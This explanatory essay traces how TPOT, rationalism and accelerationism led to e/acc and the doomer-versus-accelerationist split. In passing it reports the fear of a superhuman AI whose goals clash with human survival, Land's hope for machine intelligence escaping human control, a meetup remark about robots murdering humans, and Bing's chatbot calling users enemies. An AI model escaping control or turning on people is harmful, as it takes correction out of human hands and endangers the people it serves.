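# TPOT and the origins of effective accelerationism

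## TPOT, the rationalists and accelerationism before 2022

TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter", is a loose circle of Twitter users who follow one another, share jokes and interests, and sometimes meet in person. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI). Four pseudonymous Twitter users launched it in May 2022. Observers disagree about whether TPOT gave rise to e/acc and the accompanying hostility towards AI safety (research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe). The name "effective accelerationism" mocks effective altruism and borrows from an older accelerationism. TPOT grew partly out of people who had drifted away from the rationalist community.

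### Rationalists and effective altruists

The rationalists gathered around a few blogs in the late 2000s. Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) traces them to Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing in 2006. By 2009 Yudkowsky had moved to his own site, LessWrong, and in 2013 a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex. The posts taught readers to notice their own biases and to change their minds when the evidence changed. Some readers began commenting and later lived together, and in 2012 some of them set up the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in Berkeley. They valued open debate so highly that they tolerated almost anyone in the comments, including Curtis Yarvin, who wrote against democracy under the name Mencius Moldbug.

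The rationalists were concerned with AI from the start. Yudkowsky feared that people would eventually build a machine far more capable than themselves, with goals incompatible with their survival, and that they would not get a second try. He taught clear thinking partly to find people to work on this problem. An anonymous essay, *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), quotes the last of Yudkowsky's founding series of posts, where he describes 21 months of writing as a bet that readers would act on what they had read. He hoped some would eventually contribute skilled work to the Singularity Institute, his AI research organisation. Under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it received over $1 million from the investor Peter Thiel.

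Effective altruism (EA) applied similar habits to charity. Its followers use evidence and calculation to work out where money or a career will do the most good, and many chose to earn a lot in technology or finance and donate it to global health. The Centre for Effective Altruism opened in Oxford in 2011. Similar calculations also drew EA towards AI. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so by this reasoning even a small reduction in its probability can do more good than a great many malaria nets. EA became a major source of people and money for AI safety, which is why a joke at EA's expense could later rally people who wanted AI to develop faster.

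### The post-rationalist turn

Some rationalists and effective altruists found that they could not live like this. People on Twitter were using "postrat", for post-rationalist, as early as 2016, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. Burton's most detailed example is Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who compared his time there to a "vitamin deficiency". He had thought it necessary to sacrifice personal desires and creative work to think clearly and save lives, and he judged possible friends by whether they would make good allies in work on existential risk. Then depression and a stress-related stomach illness left him unable to work for several years, and he decided that the things he had dismissed as useless had kept him functioning. He also came to think that intuition was a powerful way to find out what is true,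 and that rationalists neglected it because it sounded like "woo", their word for anything mystical.

No one in Burton's account treats the danger from AI as imaginary, so leaving the rationalists did not necessarily mean giving up their fears. Alterman objected to what the work did to the people doing it, but Burton reports that he still wanted to learn the truth about the world and use it to save the world. The other leavers she describes objected that malaria nets and AI risk had taken up too much room, crowding out the parts of life that nobody can count. Burton spoke to only a handful of people, some of them explaining choices they had made years earlier, so her article is better evidence of how post-rationalists understood themselves than of how many held each view.

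They took up a variety of practices, including meditation, Tarot, Vajrayana Buddhism, invented rituals and a kind of psychological self-examination called shadow work. Their bloggers included Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Perry at Ribbonfarm and David Chapman at Meaningness. They also had many pseudonymous Twitter accounts that mixed sincerity with nonsense, often in the same sentence. In September 2020 Alterman tried to name the wider crowd in a thread announcing the "dawn of the metatribe", people who had political opinions but were not left, right or centre.

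*Why I'm Not A Postrat* offers a colder explanation. Early rationalism had promised that clear thinking would make people successful. The essay argues that the promise failed because society is full of opponents, so rivals copy or counter any method that works, and saying true things plainly can seriously harm the speaker. Its example is the pandemic, when, it claims, governments eagerly adopted every sensible suggestion that increased their power and delayed the ones that would have helped, such as testing and vaccines. People who had learned this lesson became quiet and ironic. The essay ties the change to "legibility", the idea that a state can tax and control only what it can measure, and that a field of evenly spaced crops is easier to measure than a forest. People who want to be left alone therefore benefit from being hard to describe.

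That is how illegibility became a virtue, and it annoyed outsiders. Yudkowsky joked in December 2020 that nobody could summarise the postrat thesis because there wasn't one. A critic wrote the essay, but xiqo, an insider, agrees with it on this point. In *discovering the postrat canon in the community archive*, xiqo calls illegibility a big value of "old school" TPOT but explains it more gently, saying the scene was young and needed time to develop before strangers understood it. xiqo has since worked against that value by starting the Community Archive, a public collection of tweets that members donate.

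### How the circle formed on Twitter

The best account of how post-rationalism turned into TPOT is by Rao, who denies having been part of it. In the preface to a collection of his tweets, he recalls that by 2015 Twitter held many distinct subcultures that still shared one public square. Perry was the "instigating figure" of postrat Twitter. Rao's blog, Ribbonfarm, was a landmark for some of these groups between about 2014 and 2018, and people who had met on Twitter came to its annual event, Refactor Camp. TPOT appeared towards the end of those years, "partly a descendant of postrat twitter". Its members later included Ribbonfarm in their founding story, somewhat awkwardly in Rao's view. He describes himself as a sort of distant uncle, a generation older and "politically a world away".

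Rao's "partly" differs from the accounts of Burton, who treats TPOT as a joke name for the post-rationalists, and Know Your Meme, which gives the two a single entry. Rao is writing from memory and has reasons to keep his distance, but his version seems more accurate here, because the circle grew a great deal during the pandemic and many who arrived then had never been rationalists. A Twitter thread from February 2022, *simclusters 3*, apparently by @deepfates, opens by telling readers that for many of them this was probably their first cluster on Twitter, and perhaps their first online community of any kind.

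The thread's author also argues that Twitter's software helped create the circle. Twitter had published a paper on SimClusters, a method that sorts users into artificial communities. By this account, the method separates large accounts from small ones (the author guesses the line is near 10,000 followers) and groups the small accounts by which large ones they follow, so two people can land in the same cluster even if they have never spoken. The author suspects that Twitter then filled people's feeds mostly from their own cluster, but admits that the paper offers no hard evidence for this. People would see the same few hundred others every day, reply to them in real time, and feel that they had found a community. Popular accounts coined in-jokes, and getting the joke showed who belonged. "Ingroup", an early name for the circle, was ironic until people who wanted to be in the group started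 using it in earnest.

Newcomers joined TPOT mostly by replying to people. *Christine's Guide to (one of many) TPOT(s)* (christineist, 2022) advises them to follow accounts that discuss something they like, answer those accounts' tweets, and after several good exchanges move to private messages and perhaps a video call. Accounts that follow each other are "mutuals", and a person with enough of them begins to feel known. People announced local events in group chats for cities such as New York and Seattle. Nobody had to approve newcomers, and the guide warns that this also lets in bad actors and that some people in TPOT hate each other.

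Vibecamp, the largest gathering, began as a joke in 2021, when people posted absurd pictures captioned as how they imagined a festival that did not yet exist. A small team then hired a summer camp two hours from Austin, Texas, and sold tickets. In the 2024 essay *why vibecamp*, the attendee mattiasinspace remembers a few hundred near-strangers coming to the first one, in spring 2022, with little in common except how they posted. In their announcement, the organizers blamed the lockdowns for all the energy that had gone online, used the variant name "This Corner of Twitter", and said the community had no clear boundaries for membership.

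### Accelerationism from Nick Land to the "/acc" labels

Accelerationism comes from philosophy departments, unlike rationalism, which grew out of blogs about bias. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land led a group at the University of Warwick, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, that mixed French theory with science fiction and dance music. Land took from the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari the idea that capitalism dissolves fixed customs, roles and borders, and he wanted this to continue without limit. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) contrasts capitalism with a thermostat. A thermostat keeps a room stable by correcting every change in temperature, whereas under capitalism commerce and industry feed each other, so the process keeps accelerating. Land expected it to end in machine intelligence that escapes human control. Yudkowsky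 expected something similar if nobody intervened, but Land did not think anyone should try to prevent it.

The critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" as an insult around 2010. In 2013 two left-wing writers, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, adopted the word for a manifesto that proposed taking over capitalism's technology and using it to get beyond capitalism. The online magazine 421 says the argument then split into l/acc and r/acc, for left and right, each claiming to be the original, and that Land accepted the label during Twitter debates. Noys's *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) places the movement's early life on blogs, where people argued at length, and on Twitter, where the same arguments became shorter and sharper. The blog Xenogothic's *u acc primer*, from about 2019, lists further variants, including G/Acc, Bl/Acc and Z/Acc, and presents unconditional accelerationism,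 or U/Acc, as the theory underneath them all. The other variants each attach a condition, group or outcome that acceleration is supposed to serve, while U/Acc drops the conditions and studies the process. Xenogothic's *This Great Society is Going Smash* (2020) dates the U/Acc label to 2016.

Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) conceded that U/Acc rejected political organising in the usual left-wing sense, and asked people to accept that things have limits and eventually dissolve. Cosmonaut's *The Future is the Past*, a hostile left-wing piece from 2018, read this as denying all human agency. Neither version resembles a campaign to build things faster, and the *u acc primer* complains at length about readers who reduce accelerationism to "gotta go fast". But the scene did leave behind on Twitter a naming pattern (a letter, a slash, "acc") and a body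 of writing by Land, and anyone could pick up both without knowing any post-rationalists. There was still some exchange between the two scenes. For example, mattiasinspace describes Vibecamp using the word "hyperstition", a term from Land's circle for an idea that makes itself true by spreading.

### Who counts as TPOT

It is hard to establish that someone "was TPOT" because few people described themselves as part of it. Rao says he never saw himself as part of TPOT, but Know Your Meme lists him among its prominent people, and xiqo counts his account among the important ones in the scene. mattiasinspace reports that new acquaintances at every Vibecamp event described themselves "with freakish consistency" as outsiders to TPOT, and that even people who plainly led the scene said they were drifting away from it.

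Follow links look more objective as a test of membership, but somebody still has to decide how many are enough. When an unfamiliar tweet turned up in the archive project, xiqo judged its author remote because the two shared only 17 mutuals. anantham's *map-tpot* software uses the Community Archive's data to compute which accounts are central and which cluster together. But the archive relies on people who chose to donate, so several well-known accounts are missing, including Rao's, as xiqo found. Links also include people who only read and reply. After police arrested Luigi Mangione in December 2024 on suspicion of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare, strangers went through his Twitter account, and Know Your Meme reported that many of them associated him with TPOT because he had regularly interacted with its members.

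Others can confirm who attended Vibecamp, but anyone could buy a ticket. Shen, in *notes from vibecamp*, went to the second event in 2023 while feeling "adjacent to" the scene. Yarvin also went, for one night, over the objections of people who thought the organisers should have kept him out. Defining membership by attendance would include Yarvin but exclude a devoted poster who never went. A writer can therefore tie e/acc to TPOT by counting mutual followers or tickets, or separate them by quoting members' own disclaimers, without getting a fact wrong.

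## How effective accelerationism was founded in 2022

Effective accelerationism began in late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the platform's live group audio rooms. Most of what is known about those conversations comes from two participants, bayeslord and Beff Jezos. Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who confirmed his identity in December 2023 after Forbes had worked it out. The two described the conversations in March 2023, about nine months after the launch, in a Space with the investor Marc Andreessen, who agreed with nearly everything they said. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* is a transcript of that Space with many gaps and typing errors. But Nadia Asparouhova quotes one of Jezos's remarks from the same Space in almost identical words in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), which suggests that the transcript is accurate in substance.

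bayeslord remembered 5 or 10 people in a room, perhaps 20, at three or four in the morning. Over "a month or two" they worked out a set of beliefs that bayeslord thought many people already held without having a word for them, and then they gave it a joke name. When the rooms began is less certain. Jezos put them in 2021 when he retold the story in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), while Asparouhova puts them in the early days of the pandemic. Either date fits bayeslord's month or two if the group spent a long time simply talking and only started turning the talk into a doctrine in the spring of 2022.

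Jezos worked at Google X, the research lab of Google's parent company, which was so secretive that he couldn't get to know even his colleagues. He wanted to meet "people in tech", and he credited Twitter's algorithm with bringing together like-minded people who lived far apart. The *simclusters 3* thread had explained TPOT in much the same way a few months before the launch. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), he adds that a pseudonymous account let him think things he had not allowed himself to under his own name. According to Asparouhova, many of the others also worked for large technology companies and used pseudonyms so that they could complain without getting in trouble at work.

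### The tweets and newsletter of 31 May

The written record starts just after midnight on 31 May 2022, in tweets that Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* preserves as screenshots. @creatine_cycle wrote "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged @zestular, @bayeslord and @BasedBeff, the handle Jezos used before he lost that account and became @BasedBeffJezos. Within minutes @zestular replied with the name: "e/acc. effective accelerationism".

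The same day, @zestular published a newsletter under the name swarthy with ten numbered claims. Swarthy wrote that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve "the light of consciousness", and illustrated the phrase with a 2018 tweet by Elon Musk. According to the newsletter, technology and markets form a single force, technocapital, which is growing more powerful and which nobody can stop. Swarthy also claimed that whoever first controls the settings of AI will have immense influence over the future of consciousness, and that people can still affect how this turns out. The tenth claim defines e/acc as ideas and practices that aim to make a "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, so that consciousness can flourish afterwards. Between the claims, swarthy pasted tweets by the other founders and lines from Land's 2017 introduction to accelerationism.

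In the sixth claim, swarthy wrote that as technology advances, it becomes easier to extinguish all conscious life in our part of the universe, but concluded only that stalling progress is risky too. So the first definition of e/acc neither dismissed the danger of extinction nor attacked safety researchers. Jezos was more openly hostile in a tweet on 1 June, describing e/acc as what happens when machine-learning engineers have had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be AI's gatekeepers. Others, he wrote, could help "unleash the beast, or get out of the way".

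Jezos said in March 2023 that he thought "Zesty" had come up with the name, and the reply of 31 May supports this. In 2024 he recalled that the first post had appeared on his own original Substack, to which he had since lost access. But the principles that he helped publish in July 2022 refer to "the original post by Swarthy", and Know Your Meme also credits swarthy. The July credit, given six weeks after the event, deserves more trust than a recollection twenty months later, although Jezos may have been thinking of another early post that has since disappeared.

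By 2023, only two of the four founders remained in public view. bayeslord said @zestular was taking a break from Twitter. Moment of Zen, a technology podcast, presented only bayeslord and Jezos as the anonymous founders, and Fridman introduced Verdon as the movement's creator. Studio Dirt reported that e/acc called itself leaderless but that Jezos was its most recognisable figure. The surviving explanations of why e/acc began therefore leave out the person who named it and wrote its first definition.

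The movement was also very small. A tweet by Jezos had one retweet and three likes when swarthy pasted it into the newsletter. On 19 June, @Andr3jH posted a mock flag for the movement, with small stars for "technology, market, alignment and poasting". The post got about 200 likes over the next ten months. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want, which is a central aim of AI safety, so at least one early admirer saw no conflict between the movement and AI safety.

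### What "tech Twitter schizosphere" meant

Jezos also wrote a more formal announcement, which began "Introducing effective accelerationism" and called e/acc "a direct product [of the] tech Twitter schizosphere". Asparouhova dates it to May 2022. The name was coined only hours before the month ended, so he must have posted it on or about the 31st. He later admitted to her that it was a bit of a "shitpost", meaning a deliberately silly post.

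A founder's account of where his movement came from is important evidence, but it is hard to tell what he meant by "schizosphere". Nobody seems to have defined the word at the time, and no other use of it from 2022 has turned up. It probably derives from "schizoposting", internet slang for posts that imitate psychosis, usually as a joke, with wild connections and talk of hidden forces. People posted like this on Reddit and the message board 4chan as well as on Twitter, so the style was not unique to TPOT.

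Jezos's phrase "tech Twitter schizosphere" may have included TPOT. Know Your Meme lists technology and science among TPOT's usual subjects, and some of its accounts would easily fit the description. But Jezos could have used the more exact term "TPOT", which christineist, in a guide written within weeks of his tweet, treated as a name newcomers would already have met. He chose "tech Twitter", which matches how he later described the people he had been looking for. The political scientist Samo Burja reacted to the launch by lamenting that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword, and wondered whether this was unavoidable for "Twitter subcultures", without saying which ones.

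Jezos most likely meant the strange, joking part of tech Twitter, which overlapped with TPOT but extended well beyond it. Quoting him as admitting that TPOT produced e/acc would overstate what he said.

### The founders' reasons

In March 2023, Jezos said that thinking about the eventual heat death of the universe can lead a physicist to conclude that nothing has a point, and that he came out of this despair by understanding what had driven life and intelligence forward. He then saw talented friends become depressed about the future because, in his view, they had read too much LessWrong and Yudkowsky. He said he had heard of friends who killed themselves. In the 2024 retelling, these are "friends of friends" in and around EA, and he gives no details that anyone could check. He wanted to make optimism as contagious as the pessimism, and he called the result a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity".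 A meme here is any idea that spreads by imitation.

The group mocked effective altruism (EA) partly for fun. Jezos said they bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and over a dislike of what he called hall monitors, people who want to supervise everyone else. EA was popular, so they decided to "troll them a bit" with the name. EA seemed to bayeslord like a version of Protestant guilt, in which people must make up for existing by giving back, and bayeslord complained that it was "not fun."

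Jezos also said e/acc was "cooked up" among gifted engineers at large technology companies who felt crushed by bureaucracy, and he wanted to tell them that they could quit and build something. According to Asparouhova, he left his own employer after three years, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and eventually borrowed money to start a company, buying $100,000 worth of the graphics chips that run AI models. An engineer could share this complaint about employers without having any opinion about AI risk, which probably helps explain why e/acc appealed to people outside AI.

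bayeslord's alarm was about politics. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on what he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. By bayeslord's account, which bayeslord admits is a loose paraphrase, Bostrom recommends keeping civilisation stable through a world government, predictive policing and a global panopticon, meaning surveillance of everybody. The paper is more conditional than that. Bostrom asks what it would take to protect a world in which some future invention would destroy civilisation by default, and answers that it would take far more policing and global governance than exist today. bayeslord had taken the paper seriously from the start, and it came to seem more realistic after the pandemic. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major EA donor, was meanwhile gaining political influence. bayeslord remembered discussing all this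 with Jezos "last January", presumably January 2022, since FTX had collapsed by the following one. What bayeslord feared was a group with both a theory that justified total control and the money to pursue it.

These are recollections, and in the nine months before the founders gave them, ChatGPT had made AI a public controversy and Bankman-Fried's disgrace had made him easy to blame. Some of the reasons do appear in the documents of 2022. The name mocks EA, Jezos complained of gatekeepers on 1 June, and the July principles oppose a Chinese-style panopticon and "anti-AGI factions of EA". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of what a human mind can.) The principles do not mention Bostrom, Bankman-Fried or depressed friends. The later explanations may still be true, since a list of principles would not normally record a friend's death. But only the hostility towards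 people who might control AI is well documented from the first days.

### The principles of July 2022

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on 10 July, introduced the movement's argument from thermodynamics. Jezos told Fridman that he had written the manifesto with bayeslord, but in 2024 he called it a set of notes for himself, made while he was founding Extropic, a company that designs computers around thermodynamics. The text refers readers to bayeslord's posts as if bayeslord were not an author, so Jezos probably did most of the writing and drew on conversations they had both been part of. The movement already had its name and opponents before it adopted this argument, and swarthy's newsletter contains hardly any thermodynamics.

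The argument starts from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England asked how ordinary matter could come to look designed to absorb energy. When light shines on a clump of molecules in water, the clump occasionally absorbs enough energy to jump into a new arrangement, then releases that energy into the water as heat. Once the heat has gone, the clump cannot easily jump back. Arrangements that absorb the light well jump more often. Over time, the clump may settle into shapes that are good at absorbing energy from that particular source and releasing it. England called this dissipative adaptation.

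A result in physics called the Crooks fluctuation theorem puts a number on the ratchet. At a fixed temperature T, it relates the probability of a path to the probability of the same path run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat released into the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

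Jezos and bayeslord conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns more of it into entropy, or disorder. This does not follow from the theorem alone, which only compares a path with its own reverse. Ranking one future above another also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each of them. Firewood would release a lot of heat by burning, but it can sit in a shed for decades if nobody lights it. England's mechanism could help explain how life began without showing that the universe as a whole is heading towards ever larger consumers of energy.

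The *Notes* then extend the argument to biology and economics. Living things that copy themselves use up more free energy, so evolution is a special case of the same process. Intelligence speeds this up by finding useful patterns within a single lifetime. Companies and states are "meta-organisms", made of many people as a body is made of cells. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The *Notes* therefore conclude that capitalism is a kind of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land.

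Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on Ronald Fisher's theorem in genetics that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. If every firm in an economy grows by 5 per cent a year, average growth stays at 5 per cent. If half the firms grow by 10 per cent and half do not grow at all, average growth also starts at 5 per cent, but it rises by about a quarter of a percentage point after one year because the fast growers now make up more of the economy. Jezos and bayeslord infer that a society should let people try many different things. They argue that regulators reduce variety to make the system easier to control, but cannot control it anyway because they see only part of what is happening and rely on models that are too simple. In the March 2023 Space, Jezos gave the pandemic as an example, saying that China chose one policy for the whole country while American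 states tried different policies and could learn from one another.

This is a reasonable argument about most technologies, but it assumes that somebody survives the failures. One state's bad policy does not stop the other forty-nine from carrying on. If Yudkowsky is right that there will be no second try, more variety means more chances of a mistake that nobody survives. Jezos conceded in the same Space that variance brings "more potential for downside", but did not say what happens if the downside is that everyone dies. bayeslord offered a partial answer, arguing that if companies keep powerful models to themselves, a large gap opens between those models and everybody else's defences, and an attacker has much to gain from closing it. On this view, spreading the models widely would let the whole of society adapt at the same pace. That works only if defenders can keep up with attackers, which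 does not follow from Fisher's theorem.

### From what happens to what is good

After this description, the *Notes* state the goal of effective accelerationism, which is to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into its supposed bias towards larger and smarter civilisations. The problem is that, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, statements about what is do not by themselves imply anything about what ought to be.

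A reader made the same objection in a comment under the post. In the reader's analogy, a doctor declines to treat someone's mother for cancer because the universe wills that she die and return her nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil, then spends the appointment explaining how soil processes nitrogen. All of this could be accurate without giving anyone a reason to let her die.

The founders have answered in several ways, mostly in passing. Sometimes they appeal to inevitability. swarthy wrote that nobody can stop technocapital, and bayeslord said in 2023 that the process is "baked into how the universe operates". But people can regret something inevitable, and if acceleration will happen regardless, it is unclear why it needs a movement. swarthy's ninth claim, written in capital letters, is that humans have agency right now, which is difficult to reconcile with the third claim, that the force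 is unstoppable.

Jezos has also simply asserted the missing premise. He told Fridman that the process of adaptation "is good and we should keep it going", and that people have a kind of responsibility to extend life beyond Earth because that process brought them here. This appeal is closer to gratitude than to physics, and gratitude for a process does not oblige anyone to want more of it forever. He was more persuasive when he said that people cooperate better in a growing economy than when they have to fight over a shrinking one. That is a good reason to want growth, and one an effective altruist could accept, but it makes the physics unnecessary because growth is then good for what it does for people.

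Accelerationists had a better reply to Hume's objection from the beginning. swarthy's first claim was about preserving consciousness, and a defender in the LessWrong discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* reports that Jezos values a world with more consciousness over one with less. If that is the basic value, Hume's objection no longer applies, and accelerationists only have to use the physics to show that faster growth leads to more consciousness.

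The *Notes* say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist, meaning he believes intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. In October 2022 the Twitter user @growing_daniel reported that an e/acc supporter at a meetup had described the movement's goal as letting the robots win, murder us and explore the galaxy without us. A defender of e/acc on LessWrong calls such descriptions a smear, because Jezos does not expect AI to kill everyone and would consider a decline in consciousness a loss.

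The *Notes* tell readers not to worry that "zombie" intelligences, which feel nothing, will win the competition, because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. The *Notes* give no evidence for this, and England's theory cannot supply it, because the theory measures heat, which unconscious things such as forest fires also release in large amounts.

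## How doomer and accelerationist camps formed after ChatGPT

For its first six months, effective accelerationism was too small to be one side of a public quarrel. Know Your Meme collected tweets about it from June and October 2022, which got about 200 likes each. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November. In late January 2023, a short e/acc video by @knowclarified mocking people who want to use less energy got 1,109 likes, and on 10 March a joke by @colossusofdoubt got 1,190. Know Your Meme picked tweets that had done well, so the figures don't measure how many people supported e/acc, but it presumably picked the earlier tweets the same way, so the two periods can still be compared.

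In a tweet, @colossusofdoubt adapted a scene from *Good Will Hunting* in which the hero mocks a student for believing whichever historian he read last. In the tweet's version, a first-year software engineer has learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky and LessWrong, and will believe in utopia by next week after reading some e/acc tweets. Readers had to know both positions to get the joke, so AI Twitter already had two recognisable sides by March 2023, although the joke also assumes that people drift easily between them.

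The doomer camp reached the public first. Before ChatGPT, Asparouhova writes in The New Atlantis, wealthy founders supported AI safety much as financiers support the arts, without engaging with it very seriously. After its release, a small group of researchers and bloggers suddenly became the public face of an argument about AI, with new allies such as Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for criticising social media. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2024 that many people became afraid early in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot started calling people its enemies. Many AI developers also raised their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI destroying humanity, Dodds writes in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. e/acc's founders had chosen its name to tease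 effective altruists, but less than a year later they were arguing against a fear that had spread to people with no interest in effective altruism.

### Grimes and the founders, March 2023

The musician Grimes, who knew many people in technology and has children with Elon Musk, tried early on to find a position between the two camps. On 8 March 2023 she tweeted a proposal for "a/acc", or aligned acceleration, and asked how she could persuade people to speed everything up while multiplying alignment research by a thousand. The tweet got 4,206 likes. Four days later she joined bayeslord and Beff Jezos in a Twitter Space, which a listener typed up as *grimes v. e/acc*.

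She complained that memes were reducing the debate to doomers against accelerationists with "nothing in between". She called herself fairly anti-doomer, so she was not speaking for Yudkowsky. Her objections were mostly practical. People kept coming to her in a panic, and several had sent her a recent e/acc tweet that offered a choice between acceleration and Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. She said that because of what e/acc people were posting, she had just had to beg a powerful lobbyist not to push for top-down regulation. If she was right, the founders were frightening people into demanding the regulation they wanted to prevent.

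Grimes had also noticed that party guests who wanted more interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside an AI model, would first apologise at length and insist they were not doomers. They were not even asking for new laws. One guest's impression of a few parties is weak evidence, but it is a rare contemporary account of how the labels affected what people felt able to say.

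Jezos wasn't inclined to soften his tone. He argued that ridicule calms frightened people, and that predictions of doom deserved it because physics and machine learning did not support them. He cited the physicists who wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and settled the question by calculation. The example is an odd choice because they did the calculation before the test, which is roughly what safety researchers want AI companies to do.

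Jezos also thought Grimes had misjudged who held the power. The founders were a few anonymous accounts, while Yudkowsky's ideas had shaped the executives who would decide AI's future. He expected those executives to use safety as an excuse for regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can comply with. "Now that it has traction, now we have to pull our punches?" he asked.

A speaker listed as Amjad, almost certainly Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, supported this suspicion with examples from the past few years. In 2019 OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 because of the harm it might do, then later released it without any disaster. Its successor, GPT-3, stayed closed. Programmers had got LLaMA, a comparable model from Facebook, running on a laptop only in the few days before the conversation, and Amjad thought misplaced caution had set progress back three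 years. Grimes replied that someone had once leaked her address, and a year later someone turned up at her house to kill her. A few days without harm after a release therefore did not reassure her, and she preferred high barriers around anything very powerful.

bayeslord was more conciliatory, and said there was nothing wrong with alignment research. Models are tools, and people want tools to be predictable. bayeslord even praised Anthropic, an AI company with many safety researchers, for its work on interpretability. The objection was to people who used the word "safety" to gain power, and to ideas such as requiring a licence to use an A100, a chip for training AI, or sabotaging the factories that make such chips.

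Jezos went further and claimed that e/acc was more in favour of alignment than many doomers, who had decided it was impossible. As evidence he mentioned a popular drawing of a language model as a tentacled monster behind a smiling mask. He said that anyone who shared it had already given up. Grimes told him that the person who made it was incredibly optimistic. Jezos had assumed from the drawing that a stranger was a doomer, even though he was unusually well placed to know how misleading memes can be.

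Towards the end, bayeslord was still struggling to find the real points of tension. Grimes answered that the tensions weren't real and that the problem was communication. But they did disagree about whether the public should be able to download powerful models, and about how fast AI should advance. Grimes suggested slowing AI a little while improving human intelligence through schooling, genetics and brain implants, whereas Jezos wanted markets to decide how much effort to put into each.

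The e/acc founders rejected the arguments for extinction and opposed regulation and pauses, but they agreed that alignment research was worth doing. They still insulted many of the people associated with it. In a tweet that Asparouhova quotes, bayeslord demanded that people stop claiming e/acc opposed alignment work, then added that e/acc wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

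Ten days after the Space, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Until then, people could fairly easily enjoy e/acc's optimism while also worrying about AI, but now they had to be for or against a pause.

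The letter's signatures did not divide people as neatly as the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" did. Emad Mostaque signed, although his company, Stability AI, had released the image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to use and modify. Amjad had cited that release in the Space with Grimes as proof of what openness could achieve. Yudkowsky thought the letter far too weak and argued in *Time* that the world had to shut the work down, by military force if necessary. Twitter users used "doomer" for both people who wanted a six-month delay and people who wanted an indefinite worldwide ban.

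In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk from AI. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with senior executives from Google and Microsoft. Their support made it harder to dismiss the fear as something only bloggers held. But it also fitted what Jezos and Amjad had argued in March, because leaders of the companies most likely to benefit from strict rules were telling governments to take the danger seriously. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said much the same to the Senate that spring.

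Asparouhova considers several explanations for this behaviour, including regulatory capture and the memory of how badly politicians and the public had turned on social media executives who seemed careless. She also points out that it was unusual, because engineers in earlier technological revolutions had defended their inventions while outsiders worried. She thinks e/acc was largely a reaction against seeing engineers lose their nerve. The suggested motives have no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone, but they let accelerationists reject the statement without discussing its content.

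### Tags, insults and quote-tweets

By September 2023, "e/acc" was appearing in profiles on X (Twitter until that July), and The Irish Times (2023) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added it to theirs. Many people put the tag in their display name, which is shown beside everything they post, so readers knew which side someone was on before reading what they wrote.

Most people with the e/acc tag were not famous. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, suggests that many ordinary users hoped to group themselves with people like Andreessen and Tan, and quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared the tag to naming one's college in a profile. It links a person to something larger that reflects well on them, and e/acc also gave its users a common enemy. A more critical essay,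 *e/acc towards what?*, calls the tag a gang sign that men in technology wear to feel young again.

People could also apply the label to someone who had never asked for it. Amjad recalled in March that when he posted an opinion, strangers would reply that it was e/acc. When he read the founders' posts, he found that they explained the world in ways he already understood. This helps explain how e/acc could grow quickly without converting many people, since people like Amjad already held its opinions before they knew the name.

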